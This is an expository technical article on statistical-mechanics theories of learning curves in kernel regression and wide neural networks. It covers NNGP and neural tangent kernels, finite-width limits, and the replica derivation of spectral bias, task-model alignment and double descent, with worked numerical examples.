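# Statistical-mechanics theories of learning curves in kernel regression and wide neural networks

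## Learning curves, kernels and the limits of large width

A learning curve shows how a model's test error changes with the number of training examples. Researchers can measure it by training the same model repeatedly on larger and larger sets, or calculate it using statistical mechanics, the part of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles. In this calculation, the model's weights correspond to the particles and the training loss corresponds to the energy. The calculation succeeds when it can replace the weights, which may number in the millions, with a few order parameters, numbers that summarise the whole system and solve a self-consistent equation.

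The method works best for kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training input. Neural networks are harder, but they become kernel methods when their hidden layers are infinitely wide. Radford Neal found this for random networks with one hidden layer in 1994, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). The physics approach is older. Helias, Lindner and colleagues trace it in *Lecture notes* (2026) to Elizabeth Gardner's work on the memory capacity of the perceptron, an early one-layer network. Statistical learning theory bounds the worst-case error, whereas the theories described here aim to predict the average or typical error. Most of their difficulty lies in networks of finite width.

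### Training error and test error

Let the training set hold P pairs (x_μ, y_μ), where each input x_μ has N₀ components and each target y_μ is one number. A model f has the training loss

ℒ = ½ Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))²

and its training error is the mean squared residual, 2ℒ/P. The test error is the expected value of (y₀ − f(x₀))² for a new pair (x₀, y₀) from the same distribution.

The test error depends on which P examples are in the training set, and theorists handle this in two ways. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) averages over training sets, which gives a smooth function of P that depends on the inputs only through their distribution. Helias and colleagues hold one training set fixed, as does *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026). Their formulas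 need the actual inputs and labels, and must be evaluated again at every P to produce a learning curve.

### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric function that measures the similarity of two inputs, with the condition that its values on any set of inputs form a matrix without negative eigenvalues. Kernel ridge regression picks the function f that minimises

Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − y_μ)² + λ‖f‖².

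The norm ‖f‖ comes from the kernel and is large for functions that differ sharply between similar inputs. The number λ ≥ 0 is the ridge, which sets the price of such functions. The minimum has a closed form,

f(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

where K is the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k₀ is the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and x₀, and y is the vector of targets. With a single training example the formula reduces to f(x₀) = y₁ K(x₀, x₁) / (K(x₁, x₁) + λ), so the prediction is the known target, shrunk according to how dissimilar the new input is. At λ = 0 the function passes through every training point, provided K is invertible.

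### The posterior and its partition function

The networks in question have L hidden layers of N units each. Leaving out biases, a network computes

h₁ = W₁x / √N₀,  h_(ℓ+1) = W_(ℓ+1) φ(h_ℓ) / √N,  f(x) = a·φ(h_L) / √N,

where φ is the nonlinearity, applied unit by unit, and a is the vector of readout weights. In the prior ρ(θ), all the weights θ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance σ². Training data turn the prior into the posterior, which physicists call a Gibbs distribution:

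p(θ | data) = ρ(θ) exp(−ℒ(θ)/T) / Z,  Z = ∫ dθ ρ(θ) exp(−ℒ(θ)/T).

The normalising constant Z is the partition function, and the temperature T is the variance of the Gaussian label noise in the model. As T falls to zero, the posterior of an overparametrised network concentrates on weights that fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent with a suitable amount of added noise, known as Langevin training, converges to the same distribution. Working with the posterior means the theorist does not have to choose a training algorithm, and Baglioni and colleagues regard the low-temperature posterior as a useful proxy for the generalisation performance of trained networks.

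The reason for computing Z is that its logarithm generates the average errors. Write β = 1/T. Differentiating Z with respect to β brings down a factor −ℒ inside the integral, and dividing by Z turns the result into a posterior average, so

−∂ ln Z/∂β = ⟨ℒ⟩,

which is the training error up to the factor 2/P. For the test error one adds a source term −J(y₀ − f(x₀))² to the exponent. The derivative −∂ ln Z/∂J at J = 0 is then the posterior average of (y₀ − f(x₀))².

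The remaining integral over θ is very high-dimensional, but the loss depends on the weights only through the P outputs f(x_μ). It is therefore enough to know the joint distribution under the prior of these outputs, together with f(x₀) when the source term is included.

### The Gaussian-process predictor

The easiest case is a prior under which the outputs are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel K is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariances K(x, x′). For such a prior the integral is elementary:

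ln Z = −½ yᵀ(K + TI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + TI) + (P/2) ln T.

One training example is enough to check the derivative rule. With k = K(x₁, x₁), differentiating ln Z gives an average squared training error of (Ty₁/(k+T))² + kT/(k+T). Both terms vanish at T = 0, as they should for an exact fit.

Conditioning the Gaussian on the training labels gives the prediction at a new input. It is Gaussian, with mean and variance

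m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + TI)⁻¹ y,

s²(x₀) = K(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + TI)⁻¹ k₀.

The mean is the kernel ridge regression formula with the temperature in place of the ridge. To get the expected test error, write a posterior draw as f(x₀) = m + δ, where δ has mean zero. The cross term averages away, and

⟨(y₀ − f(x₀))²⟩ = (y₀ − m(x₀))² + s²(x₀).

The expected error of a network drawn from the posterior is the sum of squared bias and variance. Variance here means the spread between posterior draws for one fixed training set, whereas statistics textbooks usually mean the spread between training sets. Kernel ridge regression outputs a single function, so its error includes only the squared bias. At infinite width, the posterior mean depends on the labels y but the variance does not, which is one of the features that finite width changes.

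### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Take one hidden layer. The input to hidden unit i is a weighted sum of the components of x with Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, and its covariance between two inputs is K₀(x, x′) = σ² x·x′/N₀. Different units are independent. The network's output is then a sum of N independent, identically distributed terms a_i φ(h_i(x)), divided by √N. By the central limit theorem, applied jointly to any finite set of inputs, the outputs become Gaussian as N grows. Their covariance follows from the independence of the readout weights, which removes every cross term between different units:

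E[f(x)f(x′)] = (1/N) Σ_i σ² E[φ(h_i(x))φ(h_i(x′))] = σ² E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where (u, v) is a Gaussian pair whose covariances are the values of K₀ at x and x′.

Deeper networks repeat the step. Once layer ℓ−1 has Gaussian inputs with kernel K_(ℓ−1), the next kernel is

K_ℓ(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(u)φ(v)],  with (u, v) Gaussian with covariances from K_(ℓ−1).

After L steps, the recursion gives the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel K_L, the covariance between the outputs of an infinitely wide random network on two inputs. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues note that the same recursion holds whether the layer widths go to infinity one after another or all together (*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, 2023). Biases, if present, add their variance to the kernel at every layer.

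For a linear network, φ(h) = h and the recursion only multiplies the kernel by σ² at each layer. For the rectified linear unit, ReLU, with φ(h) = max(0, h), the expectation also has a closed form. If θ is the angle with cos θ = K_(ℓ−1)(x, x′) / √(K_(ℓ−1)(x, x) K_(ℓ−1)(x′, x′)), then

K_ℓ(x, x′) = (σ²/2π) √(K_(ℓ−1)(x, x) K_(ℓ−1)(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

For two inputs of squared length N₀ at an angle of 60 degrees, with σ² = 1, K₀ is 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the linear kernel keeps those values at every depth. The ReLU kernel after one hidden layer is 0.5 on the diagonal and (0.866 + 1.047)/2π = 0.304 off it, a ratio of 0.609. After two hidden layers the values are 0.25 and 0.171, a ratio of 0.684. The ratio keeps rising towards 1 with depth, so inputs become nearly indistinguishable under a very deep ReLU kernel.

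Suppose T = 0, the only training example is the first input with target 1, and the test point is the second input, also with target 1. The linear kernel predicts 0.5 with variance 0.75, for an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The one-layer ReLU kernel predicts 0.609 with variance 0.315, for an expected error of 0.467. More than half of this advantage comes from the ReLU kernel's smaller scale. Doubling the ReLU network's readout variance would raise the kernel's diagonal to 1, leave the prediction at 0.609, and increase the variance to 0.629 and the error to 0.782. In general, at zero temperature, multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by that constant. This fact is central to the finite-width theories because many of them replace the NNGP kernel with the same kernel times a data-dependent number Q.

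Lee and colleagues compared tuned fully connected networks, trained by a gradient method on squared loss, with tuned NNGP regression, which uses the infinite-width kernel. The kernel was at least as accurate as the networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the best ReLU network classified 98.64% of test images correctly and the kernel 98.75%. With 45,000 photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10, the figures were 53.13% and 55.66%. Convolutional networks do far better on CIFAR-10, so this is evidence about fully connected networks only.

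### The neural tangent kernel

Gradient training leads to a different kernel. If the weights follow the negative gradient of the loss continuously in time, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) (f(x_μ) − y_μ),  Θ(x, x′) = Σ_j (∂f(x)/∂θ_j)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_j).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The equation holds for any network, but at finite width Θ is random at initialization and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for a smooth nonlinearity, Θ becomes deterministic in the infinite-width limit and stays constant over any finite training time. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), Arora and colleagues extended this result to unlimited training time for squared loss. With Θ constant, the equation for f is linear. Its solution at late times, averaged over random initial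 weights, is the ridgeless kernel formula with Θ in place of K.

The NTK has its own recursion, which for σ² = 1 reads

Θ₀ = K₀,  Θ_ℓ = K_ℓ + E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] Θ_(ℓ−1).

The term K_ℓ comes from training the last layer and the other term from training the layers below it. For ReLU the expectation is the probability that u and v are both positive, (π − θ)/2π, which is 1/3 at 60 degrees. For the same pair of inputs as before:

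| Kernel | Same input | Two inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP, linear, one hidden layer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NTK, linear, one hidden layer | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| NNGP, ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.609 |
| NTK, ReLU, one hidden layer | 1 | 0.471 | 0.471 |

At zero temperature or zero ridge, the last column also gives the mean prediction from a single training example with target 1. An infinitely wide ReLU network therefore predicts 0.609 on average under the posterior and 0.471 after gradient descent.

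Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, matched training procedures to kernels. Exact Bayesian inference over all the weights gives the NNGP predictor. Gradient descent on the readout weights alone, with the hidden layers frozen at random values, also gives this predictor, and over many random initializations the trained networks are distributed like draws from the zero-temperature posterior. Gradient descent on all the layers gives the NTK predictor, and the spread of its outcomes is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except in linear networks without biases, because their two kernels are proportional. Lee and colleagues also measured how much the NTK changes during training at finite width. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps, the relative change shrank roughly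 as 1/N as the width N grew.

### Two limits

The central limit theorem above applies in the infinite-width limit, where the number of inputs P stays fixed while N → ∞. In the proportional limit, N, N₀ and P grow together at fixed ratios, so the load α = P/N stays finite.

A network with one hidden layer shows why the two limits give different answers. Define its empirical kernel C, with entries (σ²/N) Σ_i φ(h_i(x_μ))φ(h_i(x_ν)). Given C, the outputs are exactly Gaussian with covariance C at any width, because the readout weights are Gaussian. All departures from a Gaussian process therefore come from the randomness of C. Helias and colleagues show that the probability of a given C falls off as exp(−Nγ(C)), where γ is zero at the NNGP kernel and positive elsewhere. The log-probability of the labels given C is of order P. When N grows with P fixed, the term of order N dominates and C stays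 at the NNGP kernel regardless of the labels. When P grows in proportion to N, the two terms are of the same order, and the labels can shift C away from its prior value.

With P = 500 training examples, a network of width N = 100,000 has load α = P/N = 0.005, and the entries of C fluctuate by roughly 1/√N, or 0.3%, so the infinite-width formulas should work well. At N = 200, the width Baglioni and colleagues use in their sampling experiments, the load is 2.5 and the fluctuations are about 7%. C is then a 500 × 500 matrix built from 200 features, so at least 300 of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, whereas the ReLU NNGP kernel on 500 generic inputs has no zero eigenvalues. This difference matters even though the individual entries are close, because the predictor depends on the whole matrix. Depth adds to the discrepancy. For random linear networks, Bahri and colleagues find a relative excess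 in the fourth moment of about 2L/N, or 5% for five layers of 200 units.

A limit describes a sequence of ever larger networks, so no single network belongs to one limit or the other. An MNIST image has 784 pixels however many images one collects, so applying a proportional-limit formula to real data is an extrapolation and should be judged by its accuracy.

### Two scalings of the output

The scaling of the readout is a separate choice. All the formulas above use standard scaling, which divides the sum over hidden units by √N, while mean-field scaling divides it by N.

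Under standard scaling, a random network already has outputs of order 1. Training can change them by an amount of order 1 if each of the N hidden units shifts by only about 1/√N in a coordinated way, since N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. The hidden features hardly change, and this is often called lazy learning. Under mean-field scaling, the random outputs shrink to zero as width grows, and N coordinated shifts multiplied by 1/N reach order 1 only if each shift is of order 1. The hidden features therefore change during training even at infinite width, which is called rich learning. Of the four combinations of limit and scaling, only infinite width with standard scaling gives a kernel that does not depend on the labels.

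These terms are easily confused with "standard parameterisation" and "NTK parameterisation", both of which have standard scaling in the sense used here. Standard parameterisation includes the factor 1/√N in the standard deviation of the initial weights, while NTK parameterisation multiplies the weights by it explicitly.

### Four grades of claim

Formulas for learning curves rest on support of very different strength, and it helps to have names for the differences.

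Some results hold exactly for every finite P and N. One is that the outputs are Gaussian given C. Another, which Baglioni and colleagues recount, is a closed expression for the partition function of a fully connected deep linear network with one output.

Other results are proved in a limit. For example, the theorem that the NTK stays constant during training holds at infinite width, and on its own it gives no estimate of the error in applying it to a network of width 200.

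A third group comes from non-rigorous calculation. Bordelon and colleagues derive their learning curve by treating P as a continuous variable and replacing the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. They reach the same formula with the replica trick, a method from the physics of disordered magnets that also lacks a general proof. The agreement is reassuring but does not prove the formula. In the statistical-mechanics theory of networks with one hidden layer, theorists have likewise given an informal justification for Gaussian equivalence, the replacement of nonlinear features with Gaussian variables that have the same mean and covariance.

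The weakest support for a result is an ansatz, a form assumed to make a calculation possible. Baglioni and colleagues assume that the empirical kernels of deep nonlinear networks fluctuate like Wishart matrices, which are sums of outer products of independent Gaussian vectors with themselves. This form is exact for linear networks, because their hidden features are Gaussian given the layer below. For ReLU and other nonlinear units it is an assumption, and the formulas derived from it depend on that assumption even when they fit simulations well.

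## The replica calculation for kernel regression

The kernel ridge formula f(x₀) = k₀ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y gives the prediction from one training set. Computing a learning curve requires averaging the squared error over all training sets of size P, which is hard to do directly because the formula contains the inverse of a random P × P matrix. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, avoided this difficulty by using the replica method. Their formula depends only on P, the ridge, the noise level, the eigenvalues of the kernel and the coefficients of the target.

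### Eigenfunctions of the kernel

Let p(x) be the density of the inputs. An eigenfunction φ_ρ of the kernel, with eigenvalue η_ρ, satisfies

∫ K(x, x′) φ_ρ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = η_ρ φ_ρ(x).

The eigenfunctions, also called modes, are orthonormal, meaning that the average of φ_ρ(x)φ_ρ′(x) over the inputs is 1 if ρ = ρ′ and 0 otherwise. Mercer's theorem gives K(x, x′) = Σ_ρ η_ρ φ_ρ(x)φ_ρ(x′), so the eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x). We number the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. If the inputs are distributed uniformly on a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between its two arguments, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and for a smooth kernel the eigenvalues fall quickly as frequency increases.

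The labels are y = f̄(x) + ε, where the noise ε has variance s². From here on, s² means this label noise variance, not the predictive variance s²(x₀) of a Gaussian process. We expand the target as f̄ = Σ_ρ c_ρ φ_ρ and the learned function as f = Σ_ρ f_ρ φ_ρ, and call c_ρ² the target's power in mode ρ. The norm in the ridge penalty is then ‖f‖² = Σ_ρ f_ρ²/η_ρ, so a coefficient of 1 adds 10 to ‖f‖² on a mode with eigenvalue 0.1 and 1,000 on a mode with eigenvalue 0.001. The excess error, which is the mean squared distance from the noise-free target, is Σ_ρ (f_ρ − c_ρ)². Adding s² gives the test error on noisy labels.

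### Averaging the logarithm

Kernel ridge regression minimises the energy H(f) = ℒ(f)/λ + ½‖f‖². Each function f has weight exp(−H(f)/τ), where τ is an auxiliary temperature, and Z is the integral of this weight over all functions. At τ = 1 the weight is the Gaussian-process posterior with label-noise variance T = λ. As τ → 0 it concentrates on the minimiser of H, which is the kernel ridge predictor.

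The errors for one dataset are derivatives of ln Z, so their averages are derivatives of ⟨ln Z⟩, where the brackets denote an average over datasets. ln⟨Z⟩ is much easier to calculate, but its derivative weights each dataset by its Z. Because Z varies exponentially between datasets, the few that are easiest to fit would determine the answer. For example, if Z is e⁻¹⁰⁰ for half the datasets and e⁻²⁰⁰ for the other half, then ⟨ln Z⟩ = −150 but ln⟨Z⟩ ≈ −100.7. The second half contributes almost nothing to ln⟨Z⟩.

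The replica trick starts from an identity that holds for any positive Z:

ln Z = lim_(n→0) (Zⁿ − 1)/n.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is an integral over n copies (replicas) of the function, f¹, …, fⁿ, which all face the same dataset. The P examples are independent, so the average over datasets is a single-example average raised to the power P:

⟨Zⁿ⟩ = ∫ df¹ … dfⁿ exp(−Σ_i ‖fⁱ‖²/2τ) · ⟨exp(−Σ_i (qⁱ)²/2λτ)⟩^P.

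Here qⁱ = fⁱ(x) − f̄(x) − ε is the residual of copy i on one random example. For a given dataset the copies are independent, but averaging over the shared example couples them. The calculation evaluates the expression for n = 1, 2, 3, … and then continues the result to n = 0. This continuation is the unproved step, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine it near zero. The calculation also takes P to infinity before n goes to zero, the reverse of the order the identity requires.

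### Gaussian residuals and the saddle point

The residual qⁱ is a sum of many uncorrelated terms (fⁱ_ρ − c_ρ)φ_ρ(x), minus the noise. Canatar and colleagues therefore treat the n residuals as jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

R_ij = Σ_ρ (fⁱ_ρ − c_ρ)(fʲ_ρ − c_ρ) + s².

A constant eigenfunction would give the residuals a nonzero mean and add a separate term. Treating the residuals as Gaussian removes the shapes of the eigenfunctions from the calculation, leaving only their orthonormality. This is an approximation because, although the φ_ρ(x) are uncorrelated, they are all functions of the same input and so are not independent. The next section discusses when the approximation is safe. With Gaussian residuals, the single-example average is det(I + R/λτ)^(−1/2).

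The integral over functions is now an integral over the n × n matrix R, with an exponent proportional to P. For large P, the integral is determined by the stationary point of the exponent, called the saddle point. To find it, Canatar and colleagues assume replica symmetry, meaning that every diagonal entry of R has the same value R₀ and every off-diagonal entry has the same value R. This assumption can fail in models of glasses, because different copies settle into different minima of the energy. That cannot happen here because the energy is a convex quadratic function with a single minimum.

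For small n, the determinant raised to the power P contributes

−(nP/2) [ln(κ/λ) + R/(τκ)],  κ = λ + (R₀ − R)/τ,

to the exponent. So κ first appears as the ridge plus a measure of how far the copies differ from each other. As τ → 0 the copies merge, and R₀ − R shrinks in proportion to τ, which keeps κ finite.

At the saddle point the modes decouple. Within mode ρ, the copies fluctuate around a common value with variance τκη_ρ/(κ + Pη_ρ). Summing these variances gives R₀ − R and hence

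κ = λ + Σ_ρ κη_ρ/(κ + Pη_ρ).

The common value itself can be written as

f_ρ = g_ρ (c_ρ + √(R/P) z_ρ),  g_ρ = Pη_ρ/(κ + Pη_ρ),

where z_ρ is a standard Gaussian variable that changes from dataset to dataset. In effect, the regression makes a noisy measurement of each target coefficient and shrinks it by the factor g_ρ, the learned fraction of the mode. The noise in the measurement has variance R/P. At τ = 0, R is the mean squared residual on a fresh example, in other words the test error. Whatever the model gets wrong in the other modes therefore acts as extra label noise when it estimates this one.

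That makes the test error self-consistent. Inserting f_ρ into the definition of R and averaging over z_ρ gives

R = s² + Σ_ρ (1 − g_ρ)² c_ρ² + γR,  γ = (1/P) Σ_ρ g_ρ² = Σ_ρ Pη_ρ²/(κ + Pη_ρ)².

Solving for R and subtracting s² leaves the learning curve:

excess error = [Σ_ρ c_ρ²κ²/(κ + Pη_ρ)² + γs²] / (1 − γ).

To use the expression, one solves the equation for κ numerically at each P and substitutes the result. Formally, the saddle-point method requires P → ∞, with eigenvalues that shrink at a rate depending on the kernel. Bordelon and colleagues instead evaluate the saddle point at finite P and get the same expression.

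### What the terms mean

The effective ridge κ sets the boundary between learned and unlearned modes. The learned fraction of a mode is near 1 when Pη_ρ is much larger than κ, and near 0 when it is much smaller. The unlearned modes also keep κ above λ, because each adds almost its whole eigenvalue to κ, whereas a learned mode adds only about κ/P. The modes with small eigenvalues therefore regularise those with large eigenvalues, even without an explicit ridge.

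With no data, κ equals λ plus the sum of all eigenvalues. It then falls as P grows, at the rate dκ/dP = −κγ/(P(1 − γ)). (The Methods section of Canatar and colleagues prints 1 + γ in the denominator. Direct differentiation gives 1 − γ, and the sign, which is all their argument needs, is the same.) Rearranging the equation for κ gives

Σ_ρ g_ρ = P(1 − λ/κ).

At zero ridge, the learned fractions of the modes sum to exactly P, the number of training examples, whether the regression learns P modes completely or many modes partially.

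For a given total of the learned fractions g_ρ, γ is larger when the fractions are closer to 0 or 1. If every g_ρ were either 0 or 1, the squares would have the same sum as the fractions, and at zero ridge γ would be 1. Partial learning makes the squares smaller and keeps γ below 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from feedback in the self-consistent equation, where errors act as noise that causes further errors.

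The same quantities separate bias from variance, which here means the spread between training sets. Averaged over training sets, the predictor is Σ_ρ g_ρc_ρφ_ρ, and

bias = Σ_ρ (1 − g_ρ)²c_ρ²,  variance = γR.

The bias can only fall as P increases. Any rise in the learning curve must therefore come from the variance.

A second source term gives the training error. Measured as a mean squared residual, it is (λ/κ)² times the test error, so it is a quarter of the test error when κ is twice the explicit ridge λ, and zero when λ = 0.

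### The order of learning

All modes share the same κ and P, so the eigenvalue alone decides which mode is further along. Take a moment when κ/P = 0.01:

| Eigenvalue | Learned fraction g | Remaining squared bias, (1 − g)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.826 |

As P grows, κ/P falls and the boundary moves down the spectrum. Canatar and colleagues call this ordering spectral bias. It concerns the number of examples and is separate from the similar finding that gradient descent fits low frequencies earlier in training.

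The excess error is also a sum of contributions c_ρ²(1 − g_ρ)²/(1 − γ), one from each component of the target, plus the noise term. Each contribution is all the error that its component causes, including the disturbance it creates in other modes. Bordelon and colleagues find that the ratio of two contributions is the ratio of their powers c_ρ² for small P and the ratio of their c_ρ²/η_ρ² for large P. The error that remains late in learning therefore comes mostly from components with substantial power on small eigenvalues.

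This leads to a criterion for how well a kernel suits a task. Define the cumulative power

A_m = Σ_(ρ≤m) c_ρ² / Σ_ρ c_ρ²,

the share of the target's power in the first m modes. Suppose two noise-free targets have the same total power and one has a higher A_m at every m. Under the same kernel and input distribution, that target has the lower error at every P. The proof is short. The error is a weighted average of the factors (1 − g_ρ)²/(1 − γ), which increase with ρ and do not depend on the target, so moving weight to earlier modes lowers the average. In the table above, a target lying entirely in the mode with eigenvalue 0.1 would have one hundredth of the error of an equally strong target in the mode with eigenvalue 0.001.

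Canatar and colleagues call this property task-model alignment. It can be used to rank targets for a given kernel, but comparing kernels on the same target is harder because changing the kernel changes the eigenvalues, and therefore κ and γ, as well as the cumulative power.

If the kernel cannot express part of the target, that part lies in modes with η_ρ = 0, and the formula still applies. Each such mode contributes c_ρ²/(1 − γ), which equals c_ρ² + c_ρ²γ/(1 − γ). The first term is an error that no amount of data removes. The second has the same form as the label-noise term, so the part of the target that the kernel cannot express acts like label noise even when every label is correct.

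### Equal eigenvalues

The formula can be solved by hand when the kernel has M modes with eigenvalue 1/M and no others. Linear regression on M uncorrelated inputs of equal variance is an example. Let the target have total power 1, set λ = 0, and write a = P/M, with a below 1. Then Pη = a for every mode, and the equation for κ becomes

1 = 1/(κ + a),  so κ = 1 − a.

Every mode has the learned fraction a, which makes γ = a as well, and

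excess error = [(1 − a)² + as²]/(1 − a) = (1 − a) + s²a/(1 − a).

The first term is the part of the target's squared length that regression fails to recover. Without noise, ridgeless regression recovers the projection of the target's M coefficients onto the P directions that the examples span. For Gaussian inputs these directions are random, so the projection captures a share P/M of the squared length on average, leaving 1 − a. The first term is therefore exact for Gaussian inputs at any P and M, and the noise term is nearly exact. The mean of an inverse Wishart matrix gives a noise term of s²P/(M − P − 1) for these inputs, while the replica formula gives s²P/(M − P). With M = 1,000, P = 900 and s² = 0.1, the two values are 0.909 and 0.900.

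Once a exceeds 1, the data determine all M coefficients. Every learned fraction is then 1, γ = 1/a, and the excess error is s²/(a − 1). With a ridge, κ solves a quadratic equation:

κ = ½[1 + λ − a + √((1 + λ − a)² + 4λa)],  excess error = (κ² + s²a)/((κ + a)² − a).

| a = P/M | No noise, no ridge | s² = 0.1, no ridge | s² = 0.1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
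| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.550 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.316 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 9.910 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.084 |

Without noise, the error falls linearly to zero. With noise and no ridge, it reaches a minimum of 0.532 at a = 1 − s = 0.684 and then rises. At a = 0.9 the regression does no better than predicting zero everywhere, and at a = 1 the formula diverges. Beyond a = 1, more data reduces the error again. This rise and fall is a form of double descent as a function of the number of examples.

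The peak comes from the inverse of the kernel matrix in the predictor. The average eigenvalue of this matrix is 1 at every a, but the average of the inverse eigenvalues is 1/κ = 1/(1 − a), which is 2 at a = 0.5 and 100 at a = 0.99. Close to a = 1, some combinations of training inputs nearly cancel, so the regression needs very large coefficients to fit the noise in their labels exactly. These coefficients make its predictions on other inputs much worse. Noise-free labels are consistent with the target, so fitting them exactly never requires coefficients larger than the target's own.

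The bias is (1 − a)², which goes smoothly to zero as a approaches 1. The variance is a(1 − a) + s²a/(1 − a), and only its second term diverges.

A ridge limits the inverse eigenvalues, which removes the peak in the last column of the table. Canatar and colleagues show that λ = s² is the best ridge at every a in this model and always gives a curve without a peak. A larger ridge suppresses too much of the signal. Without noise, any ridge slows learning, and the error at large a falls as λ²/a² instead of reaching zero at a = 1.

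### Learning in stages

Few kernels have all their eigenvalues equal, but some have large groups of equal eigenvalues. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in N₀ dimensions and the kernel depends only on the dot product x·x′, as the NNGP kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network do. The eigenfunctions are then spherical harmonics, the analogues of sines and cosines on a sphere. All harmonics of degree k have the same eigenvalue, and there are about N₀ᵏ/k! of them. For N₀ = 100, there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

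In high dimension these groups separate. When P is comparable to the number of harmonics of degree k, the regression has already learned the lower degrees and has barely started on the higher ones. Canatar and colleagues find that degree k then follows the equal-eigenvalue formula, with a equal to P divided by the size of the group and with an effective ridge and noise

λ_k = (λ + Σ_(j>k) E_j)/E_k,  s_k² = (s² + Σ_(j>k) p_j)/p_k.

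E_j is the sum of the eigenvalues of degree j, and p_j is the target's power in that degree. The kernel's higher degrees act as a ridge, and the target's higher degrees act as noise. Each stage can have its own peak, near where P equals the size of the group, so a learning curve may rise and fall several times.

Whether a peak appears depends on the balance between s_k² and λ_k. When the spectrum decays rapidly, the higher degrees provide little regularisation for the current one, so peaks are more likely. Canatar and colleagues computed the NTK spectrum of ReLU networks at several depths and found that E_k decays more slowly in deeper networks. In the NTK limit, deeper networks therefore have a larger effective ridge at low degrees, even without an explicit ridge.

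### Power-law spectra

For many kernels the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank. Let η_ρ = ρ^(−b) with b > 1, let the target's power be c_ρ² = ρ^(−q) with q > 1, and start with no ridge and no noise. Define ρ* as the rank at which Pη_ρ = κ, so that the regression has half-learned mode ρ*. The learned fractions are then

g_ρ = 1/(1 + (ρ/ρ*)^b),

and at zero ridge they add up to P. For large P an integral can replace the sum:

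P = ρ* ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^b) = ρ* (π/b)/sin(π/b).

So ρ* is proportional to P. With b = 2 the constant of proportionality is 2/π, so mode 637 is half learned after 1,000 examples. The effective ridge is κ = P(ρ*)^(−b), which falls as P^(1−b). A similar integral over g_ρ² gives γ = 1 − 1/b, a constant, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) approaches b and does not affect the exponent.

What remains is the bias sum, Σ_ρ c_ρ²(1 − g_ρ)². Modes beyond ρ* keep nearly all their error and contribute about Σ_(ρ>ρ*) ρ^(−q), which scales as P^(−(q−1)). Modes far below ρ* have the small factor (ρ/ρ*)^(2b). Their total scales in the same way if q < 2b + 1. For larger q the first few modes dominate it, and it falls as P^(−2b). The slower of the two decays wins:

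excess error ∝ P^(−min(q−1, 2b)).

With b = 2, ten times as much data reduces the error tenfold for a target with q = 2 and a hundredfold for q = 3. Beyond q = 5, making the target smoother doesn't increase the exponent, which stays at 4.

Canatar and colleagues offer a rougher rule that, after P examples, the error roughly equals the target's power in all modes beyond the P-th. This rule gives the exponent q − 1 but omits the limit at 2b because it treats the early modes as perfectly learned, so it underestimates the error for very smooth targets.

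With noise but no ridge, the noise term γs²/(1 − γ) tends to (b − 1)s², so the excess error levels off above zero. At b = 2 this plateau equals the noise variance. A fixed ridge removes the plateau. Once κ is close to λ, it stops falling, ρ* grows only as (P/λ)^(1/b), and the noise term decreases as P^(−(b−1)/b). However, the ridge also slows learning of the target, whose exponent becomes min(q−1, 2b)/b.

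These exponents link measurable properties of a kernel and a task to the slope of a learning curve on a log-log plot. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studies this slope for infinitely wide convolutional networks. In high dimension, generic targets usually have exponents close to zero, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Favero shows that convolutional kernels can avoid this problem when the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input.

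### Gaussian processes and field theory

The equation for κ is older than its use in kernel regression. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, considered a target drawn at random from the same Gaussian process that the learner uses as its prior, with the correct noise level. They asked how the posterior covariance changes when one more example arrives, and made the two approximations that Bordelon and colleagues later took over, a continuous P and a ratio of averages. The average error ε then satisfies

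ε = Σ_ρ [1/η_ρ + P/(s² + ε)]⁻¹.

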